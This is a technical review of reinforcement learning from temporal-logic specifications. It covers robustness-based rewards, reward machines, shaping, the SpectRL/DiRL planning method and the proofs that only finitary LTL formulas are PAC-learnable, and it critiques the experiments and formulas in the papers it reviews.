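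Li and colleagues chose relative entropy policy search, a learning algorithm that needs no reward at individual steps. It performs a batch of runs, gives each run a single score and weights the run by the exponential of that score. It then shifts the policy towards the heavily weighted runs, limiting how far each update can move it. The robustness of the whole run can serve directly as the score, so they did not need a sum over steps or a state history.

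They tested this on a simulated arm with three joints that moves in a plane. In the easier task, the arm's tip had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

◇□(d_goal < 0.2) ∧ □(d₁ > r₁ ∧ d₂ > r₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles' centres, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The harder task was to visit three goals in a fixed order, without revisiting any, while avoiding three obstacles.

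Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-made rewards, one discrete and one continuous. For the easier task, the discrete reward was 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. For the harder task, it was 5 for visiting goals in the right order and −5 for the wrong order, with the same penalty for obstacles. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of distances, which rose as the tip approached the next goal and moved away from everything else. They searched over the weights and reported the best result. They also tried both hand-made rewards with a version of the algorithm that learns from rewards at each step, which helped only slightly.

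Each combination was run with four random seeds. On the easier task, the well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, robustness did far better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy.

Li and colleagues scored every policy by its robustness, which only one of the policies was trained to maximise. They had a reason, since returns from different reward functions are not on a common scale and positive robustness guarantees that a run satisfies the formula. Even so, a policy that completes the task with small margins scores lower than one that completes it equally often with large margins. The share of successful runs would have been a fairer measure. The failure of the discrete reward on the harder task is probably real, because it left the arm with almost no feedback, but the size of the lead over the continuous reward is harder to interpret.

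A test on a physical robot avoids this problem. A Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then and to keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 updates of 10 runs each, with the toaster removed and its region marked only in software. For comparison, a hand-made reward combined the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper position, using three manually tuned weights.

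Li and colleagues then ran each final policy 10 times. The policy that learned from robustness succeeded every time, while the other never learned when to open the gripper. Success meant placing the toast, a measure that favours neither reward. The comparison covered only one task and one hand-made reward, and Li and colleagues note that they could not feasibly search the weights exhaustively on a physical robot. The experiment shows that a real robot can learn a task with several stages from robustness, but not that a better hand-made reward would have failed.

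They attribute the success to the minimum in the robustness formula. Only the worst-performing part of the task affects the score at any time, so the learner works on improving that part. With a weighted sum, the arm can make up for bad gripper timing by moving closer to the slot.

A minimum or maximum also has no usable slope where one part takes over from another. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) smooths robustness with the log-sum-exp approximation. For each recorded run, the algorithm follows the slope to a nearby run with higher robustness. It then updates the policy, giving more weight to the recorded runs that resemble the improved ones. In simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, or visit three goals in order. The method did about as well as the 2016 algorithm on the single goal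 and clearly better on the sequence. Robustness was a fairer measure for comparing them this time because both methods learned from it.

The theory behind the smoothing is less solid. Li and colleagues state, with only a sketch of a proof, that a large enough β leaves the best solution unchanged, but this fails for the function min(x, −2x). The function is highest at x = 0, while its smoothed version is highest at x = −log(2)/(3β), which approaches zero as β grows but never reaches it. In addition, the smoothed formula printed for the single-goal task takes a soft minimum over all steps for both the goal and the obstacle, so it scores "always be in the goal" instead of "eventually reach the goal".

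### Where robustness and the task diverge

A high expected robustness does not imply a high probability of success. Suppose one policy scores +10 or −1 with equal probability, and another always scores +1. The first has the higher expected robustness, 4.5, although it violates the formula half the time. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not optimise expected robustness for this reason.

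Large failures can also distort the average. A policy that succeeds with a score of +1 in 90% of runs and fails with −20 in the rest averages −1.1, so it ranks below a policy that always fails with −0.5. Capping all scores between −1 and +1 would correct the ranking in both examples, but not in every case. A policy that scores +1 or −0.1 with equal probability averages +0.45, so it still ranks above one that always scores +0.1, even though it fails half the time. A cap also gives every failure of −1 or worse the same score, which removes some of the partial credit that makes robustness attractive.

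Formulas about staying somewhere can also lose their meaning on a finite run. In the easier arm task, the tip was supposed to reach the goal and remain there. Li and colleagues score this part of the formula as

max over t of [ min over t′ ≥ t of (0.2 − d(t′)) ]

where d(t′) is the distance to the goal at step t′, and both t and t′ run from 0 to T − 1. As t increases, the inner minimum covers fewer steps, so it can only rise or stay the same. It is therefore highest at t = T − 1, where it covers only the last step. The whole expression reduces to 0.2 − d(T − 1).

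So a tip that swings into the goal at the last step gets the full score for "eventually always", while one that stayed there for 150 steps and then drifted out gets a negative score. Reversing the operators to □◇ gives the same result, because a fixed end to the run removes the difference between visiting an office repeatedly and staying there forever. Signal temporal logic solves this here, because ◇[0,150]□[0,49] requires the tip to stay in the goal for 50 consecutive steps.

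The choice of units can also change which route the learner prefers. Suppose one route has a margin of 0.3 m at the box and 0.1 m at the puddle, and another has 0.2 m and 0.4 m. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second route scores higher. If a programmer records the distance to the puddle in centimetres, the puddle margins become 10 and 40, the scores become 0.3 and 0.2, and the first route scores higher, even though both routes satisfy the formula in either unit.

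Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may devote all its effort to one part of a formula if that part varies on a different scale from the others. Baxter's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it by hand to match the distances. Choosing these scales is much like choosing the weights in an ordinary reward function, although a wrong scale can't turn a violation into a success.

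A last difficulty is that nested minima and maxima are easy to get wrong on paper. The toast formula includes □¬(table ∨ toaster), which means that the gripper must never be in either region. "Or" takes the maximum and negation flips the sign, so the score at each step should be

−max(ρ_table, ρ_toaster) = min(−ρ_table, −ρ_toaster)

The published formula has max(−ρ_table, −ρ_toaster) instead. If the gripper is 2 cm inside the toaster region and 30 cm from the table, the correct score is −0.02, but the printed version gives +0.3. It registers a violation only if the gripper is in both regions at once. This appears to be a printing error that may not be in the code. Li and colleagues report that the robot received a negative reward inside the toaster region, which became more negative with depth. The printed version would not have produced this. The error is a reason to let a program derive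 the reward from the formula, as they propose.

### Feedback before the end of the run

The robustness of a whole run measures how good the run was, but doesn't show which steps were at fault. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, therefore compute a reward at every step. Their quantitative reward monitor has registers that hold running minima and maxima. After each step, it updates the registers and outputs the formula's score for the run so far. All scores lie between 0 and 1. For example, when a pole is balanced on a cart, "balanced" scores 1 if the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. Once a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run.

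They compared these quantitative monitors with Boolean ones, which reward only full satisfaction, and with the reward functions supplied with each of 12 standard environments. Average task completion during training was higher with the quantitative monitor than with the Boolean one in 11 of the 12. The gap was largest on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a line, at 94.8% against 4.8%. The Boolean monitor did better only on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, with 62.2% against 59.0%. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distances are less useful in grid worlds because the straight line to the goal may lead into an obstacle. The supplied rewards, which were designed by hand, did best of all in nine environments.

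The measure of task completion again somewhat favours the monitor. For the cart and pole, it is the average of "balanced" and "reached the goal", the two quantities in the monitor's own formulas. Rewarding every step also changes the objective, since the agent now maximises the sum of the running scores instead of the score of the finished run. For example, with ◇goal over 100 steps and no discounting, a run that reaches a score of 0.9 by step 10 and never improves collects at least 81. A run that stays at 0.3 until step 60 and then reaches the goal collects only 58, although only this run completes the task.

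Another approach keeps satisfaction probability as the objective but makes the reward easier to learn from. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses an S-shaped curve to convert each predicate's margin into a probability that the predicate is true. A predicate is treated as almost certainly true if its margin is far above zero, and almost certainly false if it is far below. The automaton that tracks the formula then assigns a probability to each of its states, and the reward changes smoothly with the robot's position. The physics simulator is differentiable, meaning it also computes how a small change in each action would alter later states, so the learner can calculate directly which changes would raise the reward.

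The experiments used four simulated robots, with five seeds and 100 million steps each. On the cart and pole, two algorithms that use these derivatives reached an estimated satisfaction probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of two standard algorithms that do not use them, soft actor-critic failed with all five seeds and proximal policy optimization (PPO) failed with one. All the algorithms learned the formulas that required only a single condition to become true once.

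Algorithms that did not use derivatives did equally well with the smoother reward and the original all-or-nothing version. The gain therefore came from the simulator's derivatives, which a physical robot does not provide. The designer also has to choose the shape of the curve.

Two papers from 2026 combine signal temporal logic with reward machines, whose rewards can depend on history. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the designer builds the machine by hand and uses formulas to define the events that change its state. A formula's final robustness is unknown until the run ends, so during the run a monitor computes the range of values it could still take.

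In one test, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door in a 12 × 12 grid. Its average reward over five runs was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 with PPO alone. With PPO alone, the agent was rewarded only for opening the door, whereas the machine also tracked whether the agent had the key. The comparison mostly shows the value of splitting the task into stages, which can be done without signal temporal logic.

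The logic contributed more in a cart-and-pole task, where the cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. Some policies stopped after A because they could keep collecting a modest reward there. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote a formula for being stuck, ◇[100,200]□[0,300](x < 0), which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row. Ending an episode whenever this formula became true eliminated the poor policies in all 10 training runs. However, someone first had to notice the problem and describe it, much as with an ordinary reward function.

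Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) construct the machine automatically from the formula. The machine keeps a list of clocks and of the parts of the formula still to be fulfilled, so the learner doesn't need the full history. They again convert margins to probabilities, and the objective is the probability of satisfying the formula. In simulations with five seeds, the resulting policies had higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness scores than policies that learned from robustness.

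Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The guarantee does not extend to lower returns, because the machine divides the reward among the parts of a conjunction. A policy that always fulfils one part and never the other still earns some reward, although it never satisfies the formula.

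## Rewards with memory: automata and reward machines

A robot that has to fetch a box and then take it to the door needs memory, like the robot that had to walk to a shelf and back. A program can supply this memory by translating the formula into an automaton with a few states. The learner then treats the automaton's current state as part of its own state.

### From a formula to an automaton

Take the task "fetch the box, then deliver it, never touching the wet floor". To make the robot depend on memory, suppose that its state is now just its tile, and that it picks up the box automatically on arriving at the box's tile, the only place where *box* is true. The formula is

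□¬wet ∧ ◇(box ∧ ◇door)

Runs are finite here, so "eventually" means before the run ends and "always" means until it ends.

One way to build the automaton is progression, which Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, trace to work by Bacchus and Kabanza in 2000. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. At the start, that is the whole formula, and three things can happen:

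- The robot touches a wet tile. Nothing it does later can help, so the remaining formula is "false".
- The robot reaches the box. What remains is □¬wet ∧ ◇door.
- Neither happens, and the formula stays as it was.

Once the robot has the box, reaching the door leaves only □¬wet, and touching a wet tile gives "false", as before. No other formulas can arise, so the automaton has four states, which we can call "fetching", "delivering", "delivered" and "failed". A run satisfies the original formula if it ends in "delivered", because □¬wet is the only one of the four formulas that holds when nothing more happens. If the episode stops as soon as the robot delivers the box, both "delivered" and "failed" are terminal.

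The learner then works with pairs (s, u), where s is the robot's tile and u is the automaton's state. If δ is the automaton's transition rule, the combined transition function is

T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

All the randomness comes from the environment, and the labels determine the automaton's transitions. As in the 1996 method of Bacchus and colleagues, the combined problem is an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it.

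Suppose the storeroom has 100 tiles, of which six are wet, one holds the box and one is at the door. There are 100 × 4 = 400 pairs of tile and automaton state, and in 200 of them the task is already over. While fetching, the robot can be on 93 tiles, because arriving at a wet tile or the box's tile changes the automaton's state. While delivering, it can also be on 93, because arriving at a wet tile or the door does the same. The robot has to learn what to do in these 186 situations. If it stored its last three tiles instead, there could be up to a million histories, and these would still not show whether it had picked up the box four steps earlier.

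Some automata are larger. Collecting n boxes in any order takes 2ⁿ states, one for each set of boxes the robot might already have. For ten boxes in the same storeroom, that makes about 100,000 pairs. *Lecture 2*, from Alechina and Logan's course on the subject, describes the usual translation, which first produces an automaton that may have several possible next states and then makes it deterministic. Each step can cause exponential growth, so in the worst case the result is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Brindise and colleagues think this growth helps explain why practical examples tend to be simple tasks of reaching one place while avoiding another. Formulas about endless runs need another type of automaton, such as the one in Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 method.

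### Reward machines

An automaton accepts or rejects a run, but a designer may also want to choose how much each stage is worth. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for this purpose in 2018. Their later journal paper, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, defines one by five components:

- a finite set of states U
- a starting state u₀
- a set of terminal states F
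- a transition rule δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next state when the propositions in σ are true
- a reward rule δᵣ(u), which gives the reward function that applies while the machine is in state u

A simple reward machine pays a fixed number for each combination of u and σ. For the storeroom, it looks like this:

| Current state | Propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | *wet* | Failed | 0 |
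| Fetching | *box*, not *wet* | Delivering | 0 |
| Fetching | neither | Fetching | 0 |
| Delivering | *wet* | Failed | 0 |
| Delivering | *door*, not *wet* | Delivered | 1 |
| Delivering | neither | Delivering | 0 |

The general version can also penalize things like energy use, which depend on the action as well as the stage. Machines can contain loops too, so a robot can earn a reward for every lap it completes.

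A designer can draw a reward machine by hand, derive it from a formula or have a language model draft it. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common format for several formal languages, so that researchers would need only one set of learning methods. Translating a formula into a machine still requires choosing the rewards. Alechina and Logan suggest 1 for success and −∞ for failure, and state that an optimal policy will then satisfy the formula if any policy can. This is true for a robot whose moves never go wrong. But if its wheels can slip and every route carries some risk of failure, every route has an expected return of −∞, and the optimal policy is to stay put for a return of 0.

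A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on history, if a fixed, finite number of categories is enough to describe that history. Toro Icarte and colleagues put this in terms of regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. A machine with six states can count up to five, but no reward machine can check that a robot has returned as many boxes as it took if the number of boxes is unlimited.

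Several extensions add memory. The automata in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) have counters, and Alechina and Logan note that two counters are enough to encode any task a Turing machine could represent. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, which they could use to check that a robot retraces its path through any number of rooms in reverse order. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lets the machine store values. One of its specifications requires an agent that has moved some distance north to move the same distance south next. A machine with stored values may have infinitely many states, so a table with a row for every pair of environment state and machine state is no longer possible in general.

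*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the propositions that a reward machine takes as input with conditions on the raw state, such as an inequality between coordinates. This removes the separate labelling function, and the paper's version of Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns the machine, starting with a single state. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm looks for a new one that fits every run that has contradicted an earlier machine. This approach works well when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers, but it would be hard to express "the floor is wet" as a simple condition on the pixels of a camera image.

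### Which specifications are slow to learn

A correct machine may still be hard to learn from. The storeroom machine gives no reward until the robot delivers the box, and a reward that comes only at the end gets much harder to find by chance as the number of stages grows. Suppose random wandering completes any one stage in 1 of every 20 attempts. If the stages are independent, completing two in a row takes about 400 attempts, and completing five takes about 3.2 million. The automaton for five stages in a fixed order is still tiny, so its size is a poor predictor of how long learning will take.

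Choices between subgoals cause a different problem. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a building of nine rooms arranged in a square. The robot starts in the bottom-left room and must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right one. Walls block the direct path from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, but the formula does not indicate this. A learner that gets the same credit for either room may settle on the bottom-right one and then be unable to continue.

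In their experiments in this building, most of the methods they tried did reasonably well at reaching either of two rooms, or at reaching one room while avoiding an obstacle. When the robot had to go on to the top-right room after choosing, only one of the existing methods learned the task. When there was also an obstacle on the way to the better of the two rooms, none of the existing methods learned it.

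### Using one experience for every machine state

The agent has the reward machine but not a model of the environment. After each move, it can therefore compute what the same move would have earned at any other stage of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these hypothetical results counterfactual experiences.

Suppose the robot wanders to the door without the box. The machine is in "fetching", so the robot earns 0 and learns that the door is no help in finding the box. The same move in "delivering" would have completed the task and earned 1. The algorithm records both results, and the robot starts learning how to deliver the box before it has ever found it. In Q-learning, a move from s to s′ updates the table for every machine state u:

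Q(s, u, a) moves towards r_u + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′)

Here u′ and r_u are the next state and the reward that the machine would have produced from u. The extra experiences are valid because the floor is equally slippery at every stage, so the transition probabilities do not depend on u. Tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. The 2018 method, QRM, used the same idea with a separate table or neural network for each machine state.

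Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on a grid world based on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory. Agents that reused experience learned far faster than agents that ran ordinary Q-learning on the combined states. In another test, a simulated two-legged runner had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The runner completed about nine laps when its learning algorithm reused experience, but the same algorithm without reuse was no better than random after 30 million steps.

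Reuse helps only if the agent sometimes does by accident what another stage requires. The runner also had to reach a distant point by way of four markers, with a large reward only at the end. An agent that never gets that far would have earned no large reward from any machine state, and the method was unreliable on this task. The method also takes more computation, because it makes one update per machine state after every move. Learning all ten Minecraft tasks together took 49 minutes instead of 1.3. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a physical robot, whose movements are slow and cause wear, but less so for a fast simulator.

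A hierarchical variant did better on the markers. It learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses among them, so every marker provides a reward. However, each policy is trained to finish its stage as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. On the back-and-forth task, the runner reached each turning point at full speed and overshot, so it completed only about six laps. The version with counterfactual experiences learned to slow down before the turn.

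### Reward shaping

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If terminal states have a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) under every policy. A robot that steps back and forth near the box therefore collects the same total as one that walks straight to it.

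Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone. They treat it as a small MDP in which the agent can make any propositions true at will. They then compute the value of each state and use the negative of that value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, "delivering" has a value of 1 and "fetching" a value of 0.9. The robot then gets a bonus of 0.09 for each step it remains in "fetching" and 0.1 for each step it remains in "delivering".

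A robot that steps into the puddle while fetching moves from a potential of −0.9 to one of 0, so it immediately earns a bonus of 0.9. The best policy is still the same, because wandering forever also earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and a robot that delivers the box earns 0.9 plus its discounted reward. But an untrained robot receives the 0.9 long before it makes a delivery, so the bonus may slow learning. In the experiments, this kind of shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual experiences in grid worlds, but it did not help in continuous environments.

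These potentials also depend only on the machine's state, so while the robot is fetching, they are the same on every tile and give it no information about which way to go.

### Splitting the task into a graph

SpectRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019, makes the stages of a task explicit. It has four constructions:

- *achieve b*: reach a state where b is true
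- *φ ensuring b*: carry out φ while b stays true throughout
- *φ₁; φ₂*: carry out φ₁ and then φ₂
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: carry out either one

In SpectRL, the storeroom task is *(achieve box; achieve door) ensuring dry*. A program turns any such specification into an acyclic graph, where each vertex is a region of the state space and each edge is the subtask of getting safely from one region to another. The number of vertices grows linearly with the length of the specification. The tradeoff is that SpectRL can't express tasks that repeat forever, and a designer who would let the robot collect ten boxes in any order has to write out the permitted orders.

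DiRL, the algorithm in the 2021 paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each edge and plans a route through the graph as it goes:

1. Train a policy for every edge that leaves the starting vertex. Estimate from repeated trials the probability p that each policy completes its subtask, and give the edge a cost of −log p.
2. Of the vertices not yet processed, choose the one with the lowest total cost from the start.
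3. Follow the learned policies to that vertex and record the states in which the agent actually arrives. Train the outgoing edges from those states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen vertex is a final one.

This is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with edge weights that the agent has to discover. Each weight is the negative logarithm of an edge's success probability, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities.

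In the nine rooms, suppose the robot reaches the bottom-right room in 95% of attempts and the top-left room, behind an obstacle, in 80%. DiRL continues from the bottom-right room first because the robot reaches it more often. If the next policy succeeds in only 2% of attempts because of the walls, the whole path succeeds with probability 0.019, so DiRL tries the top-left room. If the robot gets from there to the top-right room in 90% of attempts, this path succeeds with probability 0.72, and DiRL returns it. Trying the bottom-right room first adds some training time but does not change which path DiRL returns.

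Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the finished policy satisfies the specification with at least the probability given by this product, but not that the policy is optimal. DiRL commits to one sequence of regions, although the best next region may depend on where in the current region the robot arrives. Each policy is also trained only to complete its own edge, so the robot can arrive badly placed for the next one, as the runner did when it overshot its turns.

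The main comparison used a building of 16 rooms, which the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues presents as a warehouse. Each arrow below stands for a trip to the diagonally opposite room that passes through at least one of two corner rooms and avoids obstacles. Each trip adds four edges to the graph.

| Task | Edges | Learning curves extend to about |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 4 | 4 million samples |
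| A→B→C | 8 | 8 million samples |
| A→B→C→D | 12 | 14 million samples |
| A→B→C→D→E | 16 | 17.5 million samples |

DiRL learned policies with a high probability of success on all four tasks, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the baselines got beyond A→B. They included QRM; the hierarchical reward-machine method; an earlier SpectRL algorithm; the robustness rewards of Li and colleagues; and R-AVI, which also combines planning with learning. On a simulated arm that had to grasp, lift and place a block, DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples, and the baselines again made little progress.

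The pattern is clear, but some of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. The robustness method learned a policy without memory, which can't solve most of these tasks. DiRL assumes that the simulator can restart from any state the agent has already visited, so the agent can practise the last trip without repeating the first three. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from these restarts and how much from planning. Without such a simulator, the agent could run its learned policies to reach each starting point, but this would take extra steps.

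DiRL makes a fixed number of attempts at every edge it trains, even when the agent has no chance of learning it. In *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead have the agent practise each available subtask briefly and then favour those on which it is improving. In their example, an agent can take either of two keys to a door, but one key is much farther from the door. Once the agent can open the door with the nearer key, it stops practising with the other. Shukla and colleagues report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer interactions than DiRL and QRM. Its objective is slightly different from DiRL's, since it keeps the first path it learns instead of looking for the most reliable one.

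### Agents that follow new formulas

All these methods train an agent for tasks specified before training. If the designer changes "fetch the box" to "fetch the box and then the ladder", the agent has to train again. Other work trains a single policy that takes the formula as part of its input, so it can attempt tasks whose formulas it wasn't trained on.

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) used progression to update the formula after each step and a neural network to encode what remained. Its environments were fairly simple, such as a grid world and a plane with coloured zones. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) sped up learning with a training curriculum. Its successor, StructLTL (2026), trains the policy on arbitrary sequences of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. When it receives a new formula, it builds the automaton, searches for a path that satisfies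 the formula, and passes the subgoals on that path to the policy.

Robot tasks need propositions with numbers in them, such as "the cube is at position (x, y, z)". Dividing each axis into 20 intervals would create 8,000 propositions for one cube. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds the coordinates into a small neural network that produces the policy's internal representation of the goal. Nearby positions can then have similar representations, so the policy can generalise between them.

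PlatoLTL also uses shaping to guide the robot. For each proposition, the designer supplies a rough measure of how close it is to being true, such as the distance between the gripper and the cube. The potential rises as the robot approaches its current subgoal and falls as it approaches something it must avoid. These measures resemble the robustness degree, but they serve only as potentials, so a poor choice of units can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy.

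Taking the minimum of two measures can still mislead the learner. If the arm has to hold a cube at a target position, the minimum draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. PlatoLTL therefore lets the designer mark "holding the cube" as a condition that persists while the arm moves, and guides the arm to grasp the cube before carrying it.

Cloete and colleagues trained each policy with 10 random seeds and tested it on a range of formulas, with a limit of 2,000 steps. For tasks that can be completed in finite time, the success rates varied by formula as follows:

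| Environment | Success rate | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot moving between coloured zones | 94.9–99.7% | Little or none |
| Grid world with target coordinates and radiation | 85.5–99.9% | Little or none |
| Two drones flying to positions in space | 84.4–96.2% with shaping | Much faster learning |
| Robot arm grasping and placing coloured cubes | 75.7–97.1% with shaping | Near zero without it |

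Sparse reward was still a problem in the arm environment. The policy had the right automaton and a suitable representation of its goals, but without shaping it almost never placed the correct cube by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. Shaping required someone to supply a useful measure of progress for each type of proposition, which is easy to define for a distance but harder for something like "the room is tidy". All four environments were simulations with exact labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues also assumed exact labels for reward machines, and noted that if a detector can fail, it is unclear which state the machine should move to.

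## Which specifications can be learned with a guarantee

Shaping and reusing experience can speed up learning, but they put no limit on how much experience an agent will need, and for many formulas no method can. Littman and colleagues showed why with an agent that starts in a good state g and has two actions. At each step, a₁ keeps the agent in g with probability p₁ and a₂ does so with probability p₂; otherwise the agent moves to a bad state. The task is □g, to stay in g forever.

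Suppose p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.9999. Repeating a₁ satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the agent repeats a₂ instead, it is still in g after t steps with probability 0.9999^t, which approaches zero as t grows, so the satisfaction probability is 0. But an agent that tries a₂ 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. A hundred thousand tries would almost certainly reveal a failure, but probably not if the chance of failure were one in a billion. However many tries the designer allows, some values of p₂ below 1 are too close to 1 for the agent to distinguish reliably.

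Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because of the simulation lemma (1998). For any environment and any tolerance ε, there is an accuracy ε′ such that a policy that is optimal in a model within ε′ of the real environment is within ε of optimal in the real environment. The agent can therefore stop once it has measured the transition probabilities to that accuracy. If it gets a reward of 1 for every step in g, with γ = 0.99, an action that stays in g with probability p has an expected return of 1/(1 − γp), which is 100 for p = 1 and about 99 for p = 0.9999. Choosing the second action instead of the first lowers the return by about 1%, but under □g it makes the agent fail the task with probability 1, because it eventually leaves g.

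"Eventually" has the same weakness. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent that can wait for the goal in either of two places. From one place it never reaches the goal. From the other it has a tiny probability x of reaching the goal at each step, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. Shifting two probabilities by x swaps the places, and the policy that always succeeded now always fails.

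### What the guarantee promises

Learning theorists call an algorithm "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it is very likely to produce a nearly optimal answer from a limited number of samples. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, applied this standard to temporal logic. Let J* be the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve for a formula φ. The formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm achieves

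Pr(J_φ(learned policy) ≥ J* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every MDP, every labelling function, every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1. The number of sampled transitions, N, must be at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, at least nine training runs in ten must produce a policy within five percentage points of the best.

That list excludes the transition probabilities because the agent doesn't know them. If N depended on them, the agent could not tell when it had enough experience.

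The definition is otherwise lenient. It sets no limit on computing time, lets the polynomial's coefficients depend on the formula, and allows policies with memory. The impossibility result below holds even for learners that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

### Only finitary formulas qualify

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps determines whether it is true. Their proof uses a classification of LTL formulas that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published in 1987. The finitary formulas are those that belong to both the "guarantee" class, where every success becomes certain at some finite step, and the "safety" class, where every failure does.

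| Task | Formula | Every success shows at a finite step | Every failure shows at a finite step | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dry for two steps | ¬wet ∧ ○¬wet | Yes | Yes | Finitary |
| Reach | ◇box | Yes | No | Guarantee |
| Sequence | ◇(box ∧ ◇door) | Yes | No | Guarantee |
| Reach while avoiding | ¬wet U box | Yes | No | Guarantee |
| Avoid | □¬wet | No | Yes | Safety |
| Reach, and always avoid | ◇box ∧ □¬wet | No | No | Obligation |
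| Stabilise | ◇□door | No | No | Persistence |

This table includes all five common task types that Littman and colleagues matched to formulas, and none is finitary. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for most of the tasks people had wanted to use LTL for.

The proof starts with ◇box and two environments. Suppose the box is on a high shelf, and the robot can pull at it with its left or right arm. Most pulls do nothing, but with probability p, a pull with the good arm brings the box into the gripper, and a pull with the bad arm knocks it behind the shelf, permanently out of reach. The good arm is the left one in the first environment and the right one in the second.

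1. Whatever the policy, the box eventually moves, with probability 1. A pull that would succeed in one environment would fail in the other, so the policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1.
2. The best policy succeeds with probability 1 in each environment. For any ε below ½, no policy can therefore be within ε of optimal in both.
3. If the box never moves during training, the agent's data are equally likely in both environments. In at least one of them, the agent then has at least an even chance of ending up with a bad policy.
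4. The box stays put for all N pulls with probability (1 − p)^N. In one of the environments, the overall chance of a bad policy is thus at least ½(1 − p)^N. The guarantee requires this to be at most δ.

Rearranging the last condition gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001, though the environment has three states and two actions in both cases. Any bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions is the same for every p, so it fails when p is small enough. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this rules out exponential bounds as well as polynomial ones.

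Alur and colleagues published a similar result in the same year, but it shows only that at least one safety formula is not learnable. To cover every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues looked for sequences of labels in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula is satisfied. They call these sequences uncommittable. For example, staying dry forever satisfies □¬wet, but a wet step at any point would violate it. Never holding the box violates ◇box, but after any number of steps without the box, the robot could still satisfy the formula by picking it up. Yang and colleagues proved that every formula outside the guarantee class or outside the safety class has an uncommittable sequence.

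An uncommittable sequence is enough to rebuild the pair of environments. The agent waits in a loop whose labels repeat the undecided part of the sequence. With probability p, one action leads to a region where the same labels continue forever, and the other leads to a region where the labels give the formula the opposite truth value. Satisfying the formula then amounts to leaving the loop for the region where it holds, and the bound on N applies unchanged.

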